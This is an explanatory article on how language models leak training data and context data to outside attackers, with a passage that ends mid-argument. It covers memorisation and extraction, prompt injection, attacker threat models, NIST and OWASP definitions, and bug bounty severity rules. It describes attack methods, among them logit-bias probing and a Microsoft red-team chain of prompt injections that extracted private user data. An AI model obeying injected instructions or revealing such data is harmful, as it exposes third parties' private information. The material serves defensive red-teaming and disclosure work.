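# Data leakage from language models under attack by outsiders

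## What is data leakage from a language model, and who is the adversarial outsider?

Data leakage occurs when a language model's output reveals information that someone meant to keep from the recipient. A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting how a given text continues; chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The leaked information may be a private phone number from a web page used to train the model, or a contract that a company's assistant has just fetched from the company's files.

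Some leaks are accidents, and others follow a deliberate attempt to get the data, often by an adversarial outsider. This is someone who has no job at the company and no stolen password, only the access that the public or an ordinary customer has. Developers use red teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail in the ways an attacker or an unlucky user might, to look for the leaks such a person could cause.

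### How training text ends up in the weights

Developers train a language model on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares this prediction with the token that followed, then slightly changes the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make that token more probable. A large model has billions of weights. Whatever the model retains of its training documents is in these weights, since it doesn't store the documents as files.

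*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how developers usually train a language model. They first pre-train it on large amounts of raw, low-quality internet text. They then fine-tune it, which means that they continue its training on a smaller set of carefully written answers, and adjust it further using people's judgements of its output. Sensitive data can enter at any of these stages, whether or not the developer intends it. Often one organisation collects the data, another trains the model and a third builds the application, so the firm that runs a chatbot may have little idea what the training set contained.

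Most of what a language model learns in training is general, such as grammar, facts that many documents repeat, and the usual format of a letter. Memorisation occurs when a model stores particular training text in its weights, so that someone can recover it. Promptfoo's *Sensitive Information Disclosure in LLMs*, a software vendor's guide, describes the visible result as a model reproducing specific portions of its training data while in use.

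A language model trained to predict text can end up storing some of it. The general patterns of English don't predict the digits of a phone number, so a model that relies only on those patterns gives each digit of a ten-digit number a probability of about one in ten, and the whole number a probability of about one in ten billion. Training raises the probability of the digits that appeared in the text. If each correct digit reaches a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole number is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. Anyone who supplies the words that came before the number then has a fair chance of recovering it.

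Extraction means getting a model to output memorised training text exactly or almost exactly. A model can have memorised a passage even if no one has found an input that makes it output that passage, so a failed extraction attempt is weak evidence that the model has not memorised it.

Training data extraction is easily confused with "model extraction", which in security writing means copying the model itself by querying it many times. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classes model extraction as an attack from model to model. It classes training data extraction as an attack from model to data, along with membership inference, which is deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training set. In practice, one attack can help with another. An attacker who has copied a model can then recover training data from the copy, and an attacker who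 has generated many passages can use membership inference to pick out the real training text.

### What the model receives while in use

Context is everything the model is given when it answers: instructions, conversation, retrieved documents, stored memory and tool results. The weights stay the same from one user to the next, but software assembles a new context for each answer, and the user typically sees only part of it.

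A company that runs a chatbot usually puts its own instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's message. Many systems also search a collection of documents and add what they find to the model's context, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a financial assistant. When a user asks for a company's quarterly income, the software looks up documents on the company's results and gives them to the model along with the question. In an agent, the model's output triggers actions such as searches or program calls, and the result of each action goes into the context for the next step. An assistant that handles email therefore has other people's messages in its context, and one with a memory has notes from earlier conversations.

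This material is exposed because a language model receives data and instructions together, as one sequence of tokens, so a sentence inside a retrieved document can work as a command. In prompt injection, attackers exploit this by hiding instructions in material the model reads, which it then follows as if its user or operator had given them. Google's guide for app developers, Android Developers' *Prevent sensitive information disclosure*, attributes the problem mainly to the model's inability to tell public data from confidential information it has processed. An operator can use the system prompt to forbid the model to reveal certain kinds of data, but the model may fail to comply.

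Whether a secret is in the weights or the context affects who can reach it and how recent it can be. A memorised phone number is in every copy of the model, for every user, and is as old as the training data. A document in the context may be an hour old and can be reached only through the system that fetched it. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction, calling information in the weights "parametric" and information in outside stores, such as databases and search indices, "non-parametric". Data can move from the context into the weights if a provider trains its next model on users' conversations.

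### The attacker's goal, access, knowledge and budget

A threat model describes an attacker's goals and capabilities. Without one, the claim that a model does or does not leak data is ambiguous, because the same system may leak nothing to a curious visitor for years but leak data to a customer running a script in an afternoon. A threat model for data leakage needs four parts.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative systems by whether the attacker wants to disrupt the service, corrupt its results, compromise privacy or misuse the system for forbidden purposes. Data leakage belongs under privacy, but attackers' goals within that category vary widely. One attacker may want a particular person's home address, another any working password, and a third only to learn whether a certain medical record was in the training set, which requires no text from the record. An attacker who will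 accept any password has far more chances to succeed than one who needs a single address, so testing a model against one goal gives little guidance about the other.

**Access.** Outsiders differ a great deal in what they can do to a model, depending on how its developer has released it.

| Access | What the attacker can do | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Type messages and read the answers | Anyone, or anyone with an account |
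| Programming interface | Send thousands of queries by script and change settings such as the randomness of the output | Customers |
| Token probabilities | Obtain the model's probability for each token as well as the text | Customers of services that return them |
| Fine-tuning service | Continue the model's training on chosen examples, which can remove trained refusals | Customers of services that offer it |
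| Downloadable weights | Run, inspect and alter the model privately, with no query limit and no log | Anyone, once the developer has released them |

The boundaries in this table are less firm than they look. Verma and colleagues single out a setting called logit bias, which lets a customer raise or lower the score of a chosen token before the model picks one. Even if the service does not report probabilities, the customer can work out the token's original probability by finding how much its score must be raised for the model to pick it.

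Verma and colleagues order attacks by the access they require. They expect attacks that need access to the training process or the model's internals to come mainly from insiders or state agencies. This is reasonable for tampering with a company's training run, but not for attacks on models with downloadable weights, because anyone with a suitable computer can inspect the finished model as fully as its developer can.

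However, an attacker who has only the weights can't read anyone's conversations. To obtain data from a context, the outsider has to reach the running system, either by sending it messages or by placing material where the system will process it, such as on a web page or in an email. Vassilev and colleagues call the ability to place such material resource control, and it doesn't require an account on the target system.

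Attackers differ in how much they already know about the system and the data. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's weights, while in a black-box attack the attacker knows almost nothing about it. An attacker may also already have some of the data, such as a victim's name and employer or the opening paragraph of a confidential document. Such fragments make effective prompts because a model continues the text it receives. However, information the attacker supplied doesn't count as leaked, so if the attacker supplied nine digits of a ten-digit phone number, the model leaked at most one.

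An attacker's **budget** includes money, time, computing power and the number of queries they can make. Vassilev and colleagues do not classify attacks by budget, though they warn, in discussing theft of the model itself, that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get round limits on queries. We should consider budget separately because leakage is partly a matter of chance. If an input brings out a secret once in 10,000 tries, an ordinary user will almost certainly never see it. An attacker who runs a script at a tenth of a cent per query can expect to spend about ten dollars to get the secret, provided they can recognise it.

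### Outsiders, insiders and users who slip

An insider, such as an engineer who can open the training set or a contractor who can read the conversation logs, has access rights that the public lacks. Insiders seldom need to trick the model, because they can copy the data directly. Whether someone is an outsider depends on their relation to the data and the system, and having an account does not make them an insider. A bank customer who uses the bank's chatbot to look for another customer's balance is an outsider, while an employee who uses an internal assistant to find colleagues' salaries is an insider, even though the two might type almost identical messages.

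A language model can leak someone else's data to an ordinary user who is only asking a question. This suggests that a person who tried to extract such data would succeed more often.

Users can also give data away themselves. SC Media's *Leaky chatbots* reports that Samsung employees disclosed sensitive semiconductor source files when they used ChatGPT to debug code. At that point the company that ran the model had the files, but the model had revealed nothing to anyone. Such disclosures can help an outsider because they put confidential text where it could later leak. In its advice to organisations, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre describes how sensitive data that users paste into prompts can come out later through sharing, logs or misuse of context.

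### The NIST and OWASP definitions

Vassilev and colleagues wrote the taxonomy for NIST, one of the two bodies whose definitions security teams use most. They define a privacy compromise as an attack in which someone seeks "unauthorized access to restricted or proprietary information that is part of" a generative AI system. This may be information about the training data or the model's weights and architecture, or sensitive material that the model draws on, such as the documents used by a retrieval system.

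The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, lists the ten most serious risks in applications built on language models. OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* covers the exposure of sensitive data, proprietary algorithms or confidential details through a model's output. The entry includes personal and financial details, health records, business data, security credentials and legal documents. OWASP (2026) issued a new edition of the list in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the risk now arises when a system containing a language model exposes confidential, regulated, privileged or proprietary data "through an unauthorized channel". Ramdan (2025), in *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide updated in November 2026, found the 2025 entries still on OWASP's main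 web page, so both wordings are in use.

The main difference is that NIST's definition depends on an attacker's aim, while OWASP's depends on whether information is exposed. If a chatbot shows one customer another customer's address because of careless data handling, that is a disclosure under OWASP's definition, but it falls outside the NIST taxonomy, which excludes failures that occur without an adversary. An attacker who spends a week trying to extract training data and gets nothing has still mounted a privacy attack under NIST's definition, though there is no disclosure under OWASP's.

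Vassilev and colleagues also classify leaks differently from OWASP. They place membership inference and the theft of system prompts under privacy compromise, alongside data extraction, while OWASP gives system prompts a separate entry. That entry was renamed "Hidden Context Exposure" in 2026 and, as Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains, now also covers descriptions of the model's tools, retrieved policy text and anything else in the context that the user cannot see. Exposing a password in that hidden text still counts as sensitive information disclosure. The distinction is sensible, since some hidden text, such as a system prompt that says only "be concise", contains little that is sensitive.

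Leakage to an adversarial outsider meets both definitions, because someone set out to get protected data and the system released it. Both bodies also cover secrets about the model itself, such as its weights or training methods, but the theft of those is a separate subject.

### Cases at the edge of the definition

An incident counts as leakage from a model only if the protected information was in the model's weights or context and the model's behaviour revealed it to someone with no right to it. Several common kinds of incident resemble leakage but don't meet these conditions.

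The plainest case is an open storage bucket. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews reported that 302.ai, a company that passes customers' requests on to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, had left 17.6 million files in a publicly accessible Microsoft Azure store. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the files included more than 144,000 chat logs, some with dates of birth, contact details and home addresses that users had probably typed in themselves. They also included customer-support conversations from a sex doll manufacturer. The company took the data offline after the researchers contacted it, and the researchers found no sign that criminals had copied it.

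An outsider could have read all of this without sending a message to a model. The fault was in the storage, so no change to a model would have fixed it. The 2025 OWASP wording refers to a model's output and so excludes this case, while the 2026 wording refers to an unauthorised channel and could be read to include it. The distinction makes no practical difference to the people in the logs, but it determines where a tester should look, because a red team that only questions the chatbot will not find an open storage bucket.

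Deduction is harder to classify. Risky Bulletin's *LLMs can deanonymize internet users based on their past comments* describes a method, published in February 2026, that links pseudonymous accounts to real people. The system builds a profile from someone's old posts, using clues such as location, hobbies, age and vocabulary, then looks for a matching profile elsewhere. In limited tests linking accounts on the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles, 99 per cent of the matches it proposed were correct. This figure, called precision, does not measure how many accounts the system left unmatched.

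The victim has lost something private, but the model need not have held it, since the attacker supplied the clues and they were public. Deduction can be distinguished from leakage by imagining the same request put to an equally capable model that had never received the private fact, in training or in context. The original model deduced the answer if this second model would also give it, and leaked it otherwise. Real cases can mix the two, as when a model has memorised some of the target's posts and reasons from them, and then only a comparison between models could show how much each contributed.

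The same check rules out an invented phone number as leakage. Asked for a private person's number, a model may produce one with the right area code and number of digits that belongs to nobody, or to a stranger. A model that had never received the real number could do the same. OWASP's 2026 list, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine, has a separate entry, misinformation, for false output that looks credible enough to act on, and the NIST taxonomy excludes plain inaccuracy. But an invented number looks the same as a memorised one. Calling it proves little, because if a tenth of all possible numbers are in service, one invented number in ten will reach somebody. To confirm a leak, the tester needs to know that the number belongs to that person and that the pairing was in the model's data.

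A model that repeats a public web page word for word reveals no secret, because the outsider could have opened the page in a browser. If the system has a search tool, it may have fetched the page, which is retrieval working as intended. If the text came from the weights, memorisation and extraction have both taken place, and the result shows that the model can reproduce training text. It is weaker evidence that the model will reproduce a private record, since a page copied across hundreds of sites gave the training process many more chances to store it than a record that appeared once. The page may also no longer be public. Its owner may have deleted it since the developer collected it, perhaps because it contained a home address, and the model may then be the easiest place to find it.

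## How does a data leak differ from other red-team findings?

Suppose a red team reports four findings about an online shop's customer-service chatbot, which can look up orders. The chatbot explains how to make a poisonous gas when a user puts the request inside a story. It sometimes insults customers who complain about late parcels. It tells customers that an electric heater is safe in a bathroom, contrary to the heater's manual. It also gives an attacker another customer's home address. The leaked address differs from the other three findings in whom it hurts, how a tester confirms it, how it can be fixed and how the red team can report it.

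### Who suffers the harm, and whether the output must be true

The insult and the heater advice harm the person using the chatbot, who sees the output and can complain or stop using the service. The gas recipe may harm strangers, but only if the user makes the gas. The leaked address harms someone who took no part in the conversation and may never have used the chatbot. Her address was in the shop's order records because she had bought something there. She can't see that the chatbot has revealed it, so unless the shop tells her, she may not find out until someone comes to her home.

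A model leaks a customer's address only if the address it gives is correct and belongs to that customer, so an invented address or phone number is not a leak. By contrast, an insult hurts whether or not it is true, and the heater advice does harm only because it is false.

A recipe for a toxic gas, like a customer's leaked address, must be correct to be dangerous. *Attack Atlas* (Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues, 2024), a guide to red teaming from IBM Research, makes a similar point about jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model do what its developers trained it to refuse. It notes that a model that responds to a request for malware with nonsensical code may count as jailbroken but poses no real threat. A leaked address is harder to check than a recipe, because any competent chemist can check the recipe but only someone who knows where the customer lives can check the address.

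### Judging by a policy or checking a record

To decide whether the chatbot insulted someone, a tester needs a policy on what counts as an insult. "Idiot" is an easy case, but a remark like "as I have already explained twice" is harder to judge.

Microsoft's AI red team has often found it hard to assess harmful answers from models. The team, set up in 2018, had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes harms such as hate speech and encouragement of self-harm as "subjective and difficult to measure". When a prompt produces a harmful answer, testers may not know why it worked or how often it would work again. They also need a detailed policy to decide whether the answer was harmful at all. Traditional security flaws, by contrast, are usually reproducible,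 explainable and easy to rate for severity.

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who design and evaluate sets of test prompts. They argue that testers define what counts as harmful through their choice of prompts, categories and measures. They also compare four widely used datasets, each with its own definition of harm. Among these, HH-RLHF relies on people's judgements of which outputs are harmful, AdvBench counts anything that violates a model's safety constraints, and HarmBench uses a fixed list of categories such as violence, hate and self-harm. A sarcastic reply to a customer could therefore count as a failure in one test and fall outside the scope of another.

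The tester can check the leaked address against the shop's order records, so two testers who disagree about what counts as rude will still agree on whether the customer lives there. The tester must still judge whether the recipient had a right to the address, as a courier would. Checking may also be impossible, because an outsider who suspects that an address came from the model's training data usually can't search that data.

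A leak through a language model can still be hard to reproduce, unlike the traditional flaws that Bullwinkel and colleagues have in mind. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, write that when outsiders reported flaws in Google's AI products, staff sometimes couldn't reproduce the behaviour even from a well-written report with a clear video. They couldn't tell whether they were doing something wrong, the report was mistaken, or the behaviour occurred only about once in a hundred tries.

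A low failure rate is less reassuring for a data leak than for other red-team findings, because an attacker can keep asking. A chatbot that insults one customer in a hundred still treats the other 99 politely, but an attacker who gets someone's address once has it, no matter how many earlier attempts failed.

### Whether the user's intent matters

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each finding by the system tested, the actor, the techniques used, the weakness that let them work, and the impact. The actor is the person the red team imitates, who may be adversarial, such as a scammer, or benign, such as an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. Microsoft tests for both. In one operation, its testers played users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one, to see how a chatbot would respond. In another, they asked an image generator for pictures of a secretary and a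 boss without stating their genders, ran each prompt 50 times, and recorded the genders depicted.

When the harm lies in the content, Bullwinkel and colleagues consider the benign case probably worse than the adversarial one, even if the output is identical. An insult from the chatbot is worse for a customer asking about a late parcel than for a user who spent an hour goading it, because that user wanted the insult. The heater advice is dangerous because the customer means no harm and trusts the answer. The danger of the gas recipe depends largely on who is asking and where. Rawat and colleagues note that a question about building a bomb may be malicious when put to a general chatbot but relevant to a defence organisation's own system.

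The requester's intent has less bearing on whether an address has leaked. The customer has lost control of it whether a former partner spent a week extracting it or a neighbour saw it after mistyping an order number. Intent does affect what happens next, since the former partner wants to use the address and the neighbour probably doesn't. The ranking of benign cases above adversarial ones therefore doesn't carry over to leaks. An accidental leak is stronger evidence of poor protection because it took no effort, but a deliberate one is more likely to harm the victim.

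Microsoft has broad red-teaming experience, but its published account doesn't include the number of leaks or the success rate of attacks. None of its five detailed case studies ends with the exposure of a person's data. The account supports the distinction between kinds of actor and kinds of impact, but it isn't evidence of how common leaks are among a red team's findings.

### What a repair requires

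Developers usually deal with insults and dangerous instructions by changing the model's general behaviour. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that Google's safety teams respond to such problems with "long-term, model-wide safety training". OpenAI similarly wrote in the July 2024 rules of its security programme that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

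If the leaked address came from the order records, the shop may have that kind of discrete bug. Its software fetched an order without checking that it belonged to the logged-in customer. A programmer can add the check, and the model then never receives the address. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend designing systems on the assumption that a model will output any private information it receives together with untrusted input.

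If the model memorised the address in training, there is no missing check to add, and the repair is more like the repair for insults. Either way, the repair protects only against future leaks. The shop can apologise for an insult and warn the customer about the heater, but it can't take the address back from the attacker.

### When a jailbreak is the means of the leak

A sceptic might object to separating leaks from other findings, because a jailbreak is often how an attacker gets the data. Suppose the developer trained the chatbot to refuse requests for other customers' details, and the attacker gets the address with the same story that produced the gas recipe. The same weakness led to both findings, and reporting one as a leak and the other as dangerous content seems to hide that.

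However, the story is a method of attack, and exposing the address is a harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues record methods and harms separately, listing a jailbreak as a technique and data exfiltration (the unauthorised removal of data) as an impact. Rawat and colleagues observe that attackers can use the same methods for many malicious goals.

A jailbreak and a data leak can each occur without the other. A jailbroken chatbot with no private data in its weights or context may write an obscene poem, but it can't leak anyone's address. A chatbot that looks up any order number a user types will leak customers' addresses to anyone who asks, even if it hasn't been jailbroken.

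Some of the confusion comes from lists that mix methods with goals. *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023) lists the attacks that Google's red team considered most realistic. The list includes both "prompt attacks", which are a method, and "training data extraction", which is a goal that an attacker might use a prompt to achieve.

A tester who confuses the two can also measure the wrong thing. Many automated tests for jailbreaks check whether the model refused. Rawat and colleagues consider this suitable for safety evaluations but recommend more targeted measures for other goals, such as getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions. A refusal check does not reliably show whether data leaked. A chatbot might reply that it cannot confirm that Ms Hall lives at 14 Mill Lane, which is a refusal but also a leak if the attacker had not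 supplied the address. It might also comply with the request but make up an address, which is not a leak.

A single leak can involve several techniques. In one of Microsoft's operations, the testers first used prompt injections in a language with little training data to discover the names of the system's internal functions. They then used a prompt injection hidden in other material to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. Classifying this finding by any one technique would obscure the result. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise red teams to start with the impacts they are worried about and work backwards to how an attacker could cause them.

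The objection does show that a red team should record the method as well as the harm. If one jailbreak produces both the gas recipe and the address, blocking it may stop both. A jailbreak that exposes nothing today could also expose addresses next month if the shop connects the chatbot to its customer records.

### Severity and bug bounty rules

Companies have had to apply this distinction in their bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the rules of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that only 48 explicitly mentioned AI flaws. Those 48 listed unauthorised access to data, including another customer's data, as in scope nine times and never as out of scope. Jailbreaks were in scope three times and out of scope eight times, harmful or insecure output ten times and twelve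 times, and hallucinations, in which a model makes things up, once and six times.

The numbers are small, and the figure for unauthorised access overstates how much companies agree about data. Piao and colleagues counted "data leakage" and "information disclosure" separately. Data leakage was in scope four times and out of scope twice, while information disclosure was in scope seven times and out of scope twice. Companies agree most readily about leaks that resemble an ordinary failure of access control.

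The largest developers have published more detailed rules. Google opened a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025, and SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports what it pays. Google (2023) gave the clearest criteria for memorised data when it first extended its bounties to generative AI. Microsoft publishes a severity scale for AI flaws and uses it to set payments in its *Copilot Bounty Program* (revised April 2026). OpenAI (2026) opened a safety bounty in March to complement its security bounty. Anthropic runs a public bounty for flaws in its infrastructure and code, with rules dated May 2026.

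| Company | Another user's private data | Memorised training data | Jailbreaks and harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Up to $15,000 | In scope only if sensitive and non-public (2023 criteria) | Out of scope; users report them through the product |
| Microsoft | Through prompt injection, Critical if the victim need do nothing, Important if the victim must click | Important if confidential, Moderate if general, Low if public | No severity rating and normally no payment |
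| OpenAI | In scope if an attacker's text hijacks the victim's agent at least half the time; other unauthorised access goes to the security bounty | Not listed in the safety bounty | Jailbreaks out of scope, apart from occasional private programmes |
| Anthropic | Covered where a flaw in infrastructure or code exposes it | Not mentioned | Out of scope; a separate address takes reports |

Brown and Jaycox give three reasons why Google excludes jailbreaks. First, a jailbreak typically affects only the session of the user who carries it out, so its harm to users is hard to assess. Second, Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but telling whether two jailbreaks are the same is difficult. Third, any model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks. The first problem doesn't apply to a leak of another customer's address, because the leak has a victim outside the attacker's session. The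 other two partly remain, since an attacker could ask for the same address in endless ways. But a company can group those requests by their cause, as Anthropic does when it pays a single bounty for several flaws with one underlying cause.

These rules largely follow the distinction between methods and harms. SecurityWeek lists prompt injection among Google's exclusions, but heise online's *Google*, another news report on the launch, explains that an injection qualifies if the victim can't see it and it changes the victim's account. Microsoft normally pays nothing for an injection that affects only the attacker. OpenAI's 2024 rules excluded problems with the content of prompts and responses unless they also had a verifiable effect on security.

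On Microsoft's scale, the severity of a leak depends heavily on the data. Reconstructing a confidential training record is rated Important and can earn an outsider up to $4,000 under the Copilot bounty, while the same attack on a public record is rated Low and earns nothing. Microsoft doesn't treat extraction of a system prompt as a vulnerability, although it is a privacy compromise in the NIST taxonomy. Microsoft also gives more weight to its own secrets, rating theft of a confidential model as Critical, one level above reconstruction of someone else's confidential record.

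OpenAI's safety bounty requires an attack to work at least half the time. This makes reports easier to verify, but it suits leaks poorly because it excludes unreliable attacks that are likely to succeed if repeated. If a malicious email makes a victim's agent send out private data only one time in ten, an attacker who sends 20 such emails has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, provided the attempts are independent.

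Bounty rules are least clear about memorised data, so a researcher who finds this kind of leak may not know whether any bounty covers it. Anthropic excludes "issues related to model content and responses", which, read literally, includes a private phone number that a model reproduces from its training data. OpenAI's 2024 rules offered a reward for academic research on the disclosure of training data, but only "in some very limited cases".

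A flaw that qualifies for a bounty isn't necessarily more harmful than one that doesn't. Anthropic's application-only *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats. A universal jailbreak is a technique that works across a wide range of requests. The maximum payment is more than twice what Google offers for the exfiltration of sensitive data. Companies do pay for findings about dangerous content when they can define the harm narrowly, as Anthropic does with a fixed set of questions and a grading scheme.

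### How testers disclose a leak

A red team can show the chatbot's insult to the whole company, but it has to limit who sees the gas recipe, which is as dangerous in a report as it was in the chat. A report that quotes the customer's leaked address discloses it a second time, to everyone who reads the report. The tester should black out most of the address and have someone who already has access to the order records confirm that it matches them.

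Bounty rules also limit what testers may do with data they reach. OpenAI's 2024 rules required researchers who came across other people's data to stop testing, report the flaw immediately and delete all copies. Anthropic forbids researchers to download or keep such data, and requires them to report any they access by accident. It also forbids attacks that compromise anyone else's account.

These limits protect victims but make a leak harder to prove, because the best evidence is the data that the tester may not keep. For leaks from a model's context, the tester can avoid the problem by opening two accounts, putting an invented address in one and trying to obtain it from the other. The tester then knows the correct answer, and nobody loses any privacy. This doesn't work for training data that a developer has already collected, since the tester can't add an invented record to it.

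Security researchers normally follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the company about a flaw privately and give it time to fix it before they publish. Brown and Jaycox confirm that Google applies this to AI as it does to other software. Google requires reasonable notice before it will pay a reward, but doesn't try to control what researchers publish. Brown and Jaycox sum up this position as "we buy bugs, not silence". Under its 2024 rules, OpenAI asked researchers to keep findings confidential until it authorised publication, which it aimed to do within 90 days. Anthropic asks researchers to wait for its written confirmation, but leaves them free to report similar flaws to other companies. In its stricter programme for universal jailbreaks, participants sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even flaws the company has resolved.

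Many companies offer researchers much less. Piao and colleagues found that 96 of the 264 companies had no channel for reporting flaws. Safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, appeared in 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI and 18 per cent of those that didn't. This protection matters a great deal to people who test for leaks, because a successful test may give them access to data they had no right to see.

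A report can also reach the wrong company. The shop in the example probably built its chatbot on another firm's model. The shop has to fix the leak if the address came from the order records, but the model's developer has to fix it if the address came from the weights. Under Microsoft's Copilot rules, researchers should report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. Piao and colleagues cite proposals for standard report formats, legal protection for researchers and a relay that would pass reports along the supply chain. Without a relay, the tester has to work out where the address came from to know whom to tell.

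## Why is data leakage classed as a global harm?

Some researchers who test language models in several languages sort harms into global and local ones. People recognise a global harm whatever their language or culture, but recognise a local harm only if they know a particular culture, history or place. The distinction affects who can judge a finding. If a chatbot revealing someone's home address is a global harm, a tester in Canada can assess the leak as well as one in Kenya. If it is a local harm, the red team needs someone who knows the place where that person lives.

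Whether data leakage is a global harm depends on what "global" means and on what kind of data has leaked. The label seems to fit leaked passwords and medical records, since few people anywhere want a stranger to have theirs, but the researchers who defined the term did not apply it to data leakage.

### Global and local harm

In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Cohere and its research lab tried to reduce harmful output in several languages at once. They paid native speakers of eight languages to write roughly 900 harmful prompts per language. The writers labelled each prompt as global or local. A global harm is "accepted, understood, and recognized as harmful across global contexts", as when someone asks how to hire a hitman. A local harm "requires a deeper understanding of cultural or historical context". One Russian example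 depends on an ethnic slur that a foreigner might not recognise.

The writers' instructions also classed a question about building a bomb as global, because people everywhere know the danger, and a question in Punjabi about how to consume marijuana as local, because many countries allow it. Differences in law can therefore make a harm local, which matters for leaks because privacy and copyright laws also differ between countries.

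The global label applies to individual prompts, not to whole categories of harm. The writers labelled about 66 per cent of the 7,419 prompts as global, but the share ranged from 51 per cent in Filipino to 81 per cent in Arabic. Each language group wrote its own prompts, so this range may reflect what people chose to write as much as how they judged it. The writers found it difficult to choose a label, and according to the instructions, many earlier submissions had got it wrong.

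Personal data barely appears in this scheme, and none of the nine categories is dedicated to privacy. The closest is bullying and harassment, whose description mentions doxxing (publishing someone's private details so that others can harass them). One Arabic prompt labelled global asks for the address of the president's house in order to blow it up, but it probably got that label because of the bombing, not the address.

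The label is also a poor fit for leaks because it describes prompts. The opening of a web page may be enough to make a model reveal a phone number, and nobody in any culture would find that prompt harmful. A tester has to judge the output to apply the label to a leak.

Aakanksha and colleagues tested whether developers must deal with global and local harms separately. They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on examples of one kind of harm and tested it on both. In the setup that best balanced safety with usefulness, training on global examples alone cut harmful answers to local prompts by 59 per cent. Training on local examples alone cut harmful answers to global prompts by 78 per cent, more than training on global examples did. The two kinds of harm therefore overlap a great deal for the model. This result may not extend to leaks, because a model can learn to refuse harmful requests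 while the memorised text stays in its weights.

### Agreed and disputed risks

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, sort risks by how far people agree about them. They call a risk "dissentive" if people dispute its definition and seriousness, as with hate speech, and "consentive" if people agree on both. Nobody therefore needs the context to judge a consentive risk, and a working system should never produce such output. Their examples of consentive risks are revealing private information, leaking training data, and producing insecure code or phishing material.

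Feffer and colleagues applied this split to 104 papers on red teaming and related attacks. Of these, 69 dealt only with disputed risks, 19 dealt only with agreed ones, 14 covered both and two covered neither. They conclude that researchers devote too much effort to output that may be acceptable in some contexts, and too little to output that is never acceptable.

Verma and colleagues adopt the same split and give leakage of data and private information as an example of an agreed risk, "inadmissible in any context". Yet in the same discussion they say that harm from a model's output depends heavily on context, and that its working definition varies with laws, rules and social norms. They do not explain how both can be true. Since they took the split from Feffer and colleagues, their paper adds no separate evidence that people agree about leaks.

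Feffer and colleagues sorted the papers by their own judgement, also without asking anyone else, and they acknowledge that real risks lie on a spectrum between the two types. Some of their examples also do not always meet their definition. A teacher of computer security needs samples of insecure code, and a model that reproduces a standard software licence outputs training text without hurting anybody.

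A harm can be recognized worldwide even when people disagree about the risk. Aakanksha and colleagues treat the bomb question as a global harm, while Feffer and colleagues treat it as a disputed risk. Both can be right, because everyone knows that bombs are dangerous but people disagree about whether a chatbot should explain something that is on Wikipedia. With leaks, people largely agree that a chatbot should not reveal private information, but they disagree about which information is private.

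None of these three papers calls data leakage a global harm. The label combines Aakanksha and colleagues' term with Feffer and colleagues' claim that leaks are unacceptable in any context, so it depends on that claim being sound.

### Three meanings of "global"

A "global" leak may mean one that people everywhere recognise as harmful, one that hurts people outside the conversation, or one that can happen wherever people use the same model. A leak can be global in one of these senses but not the others.

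Aakanksha and colleagues mean recognition, and Feffer and colleagues' agreed risks come close to the same idea. For leaks, the argument needs two premises:

1. People in every culture object when private information reaches someone with no right to it.
2. A person who knows nothing about the victim's culture can still see that a particular leak is harmful.

People everywhere plausibly object to such leaks in general, though these papers assert this without testing it. Whether a tester unfamiliar with the local context can recognise the harm in a particular leak depends on the data. A bank password opens the account in any country, but a list of a church's members may be harmless in one country and put lives at risk in another. A tester who doesn't know that the church faces persecution would miss most of the harm. Leaking that list is a local harm by Aakanksha and colleagues' definition.

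*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) proposes a short record for each risk that lists who could be harmed and how. The card for hate speech includes readers, the publisher, and an "external group", meaning the people whom the speech targets. A leak is global in this sense if the data describes or belongs to someone who takes no part in the attacker's conversation with the model.

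The attacker is almost never the victim, since people don't need to attack a system to learn their own address. But the victim may well be a user, as when a prompt injection makes her own assistant send out her files. Harm to outsiders also doesn't distinguish leaks from other harms, because hate speech causes it too. The word "global" has nothing to do with distance or culture here, since Ms Hall might live next door to the person who obtains her address. "Third-party harm" would be a clearer name.

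The claim that a leak is present wherever people use the model has three premises:

1. The data is in the model's weights.
2. Copies of the same weights serve users in many countries.
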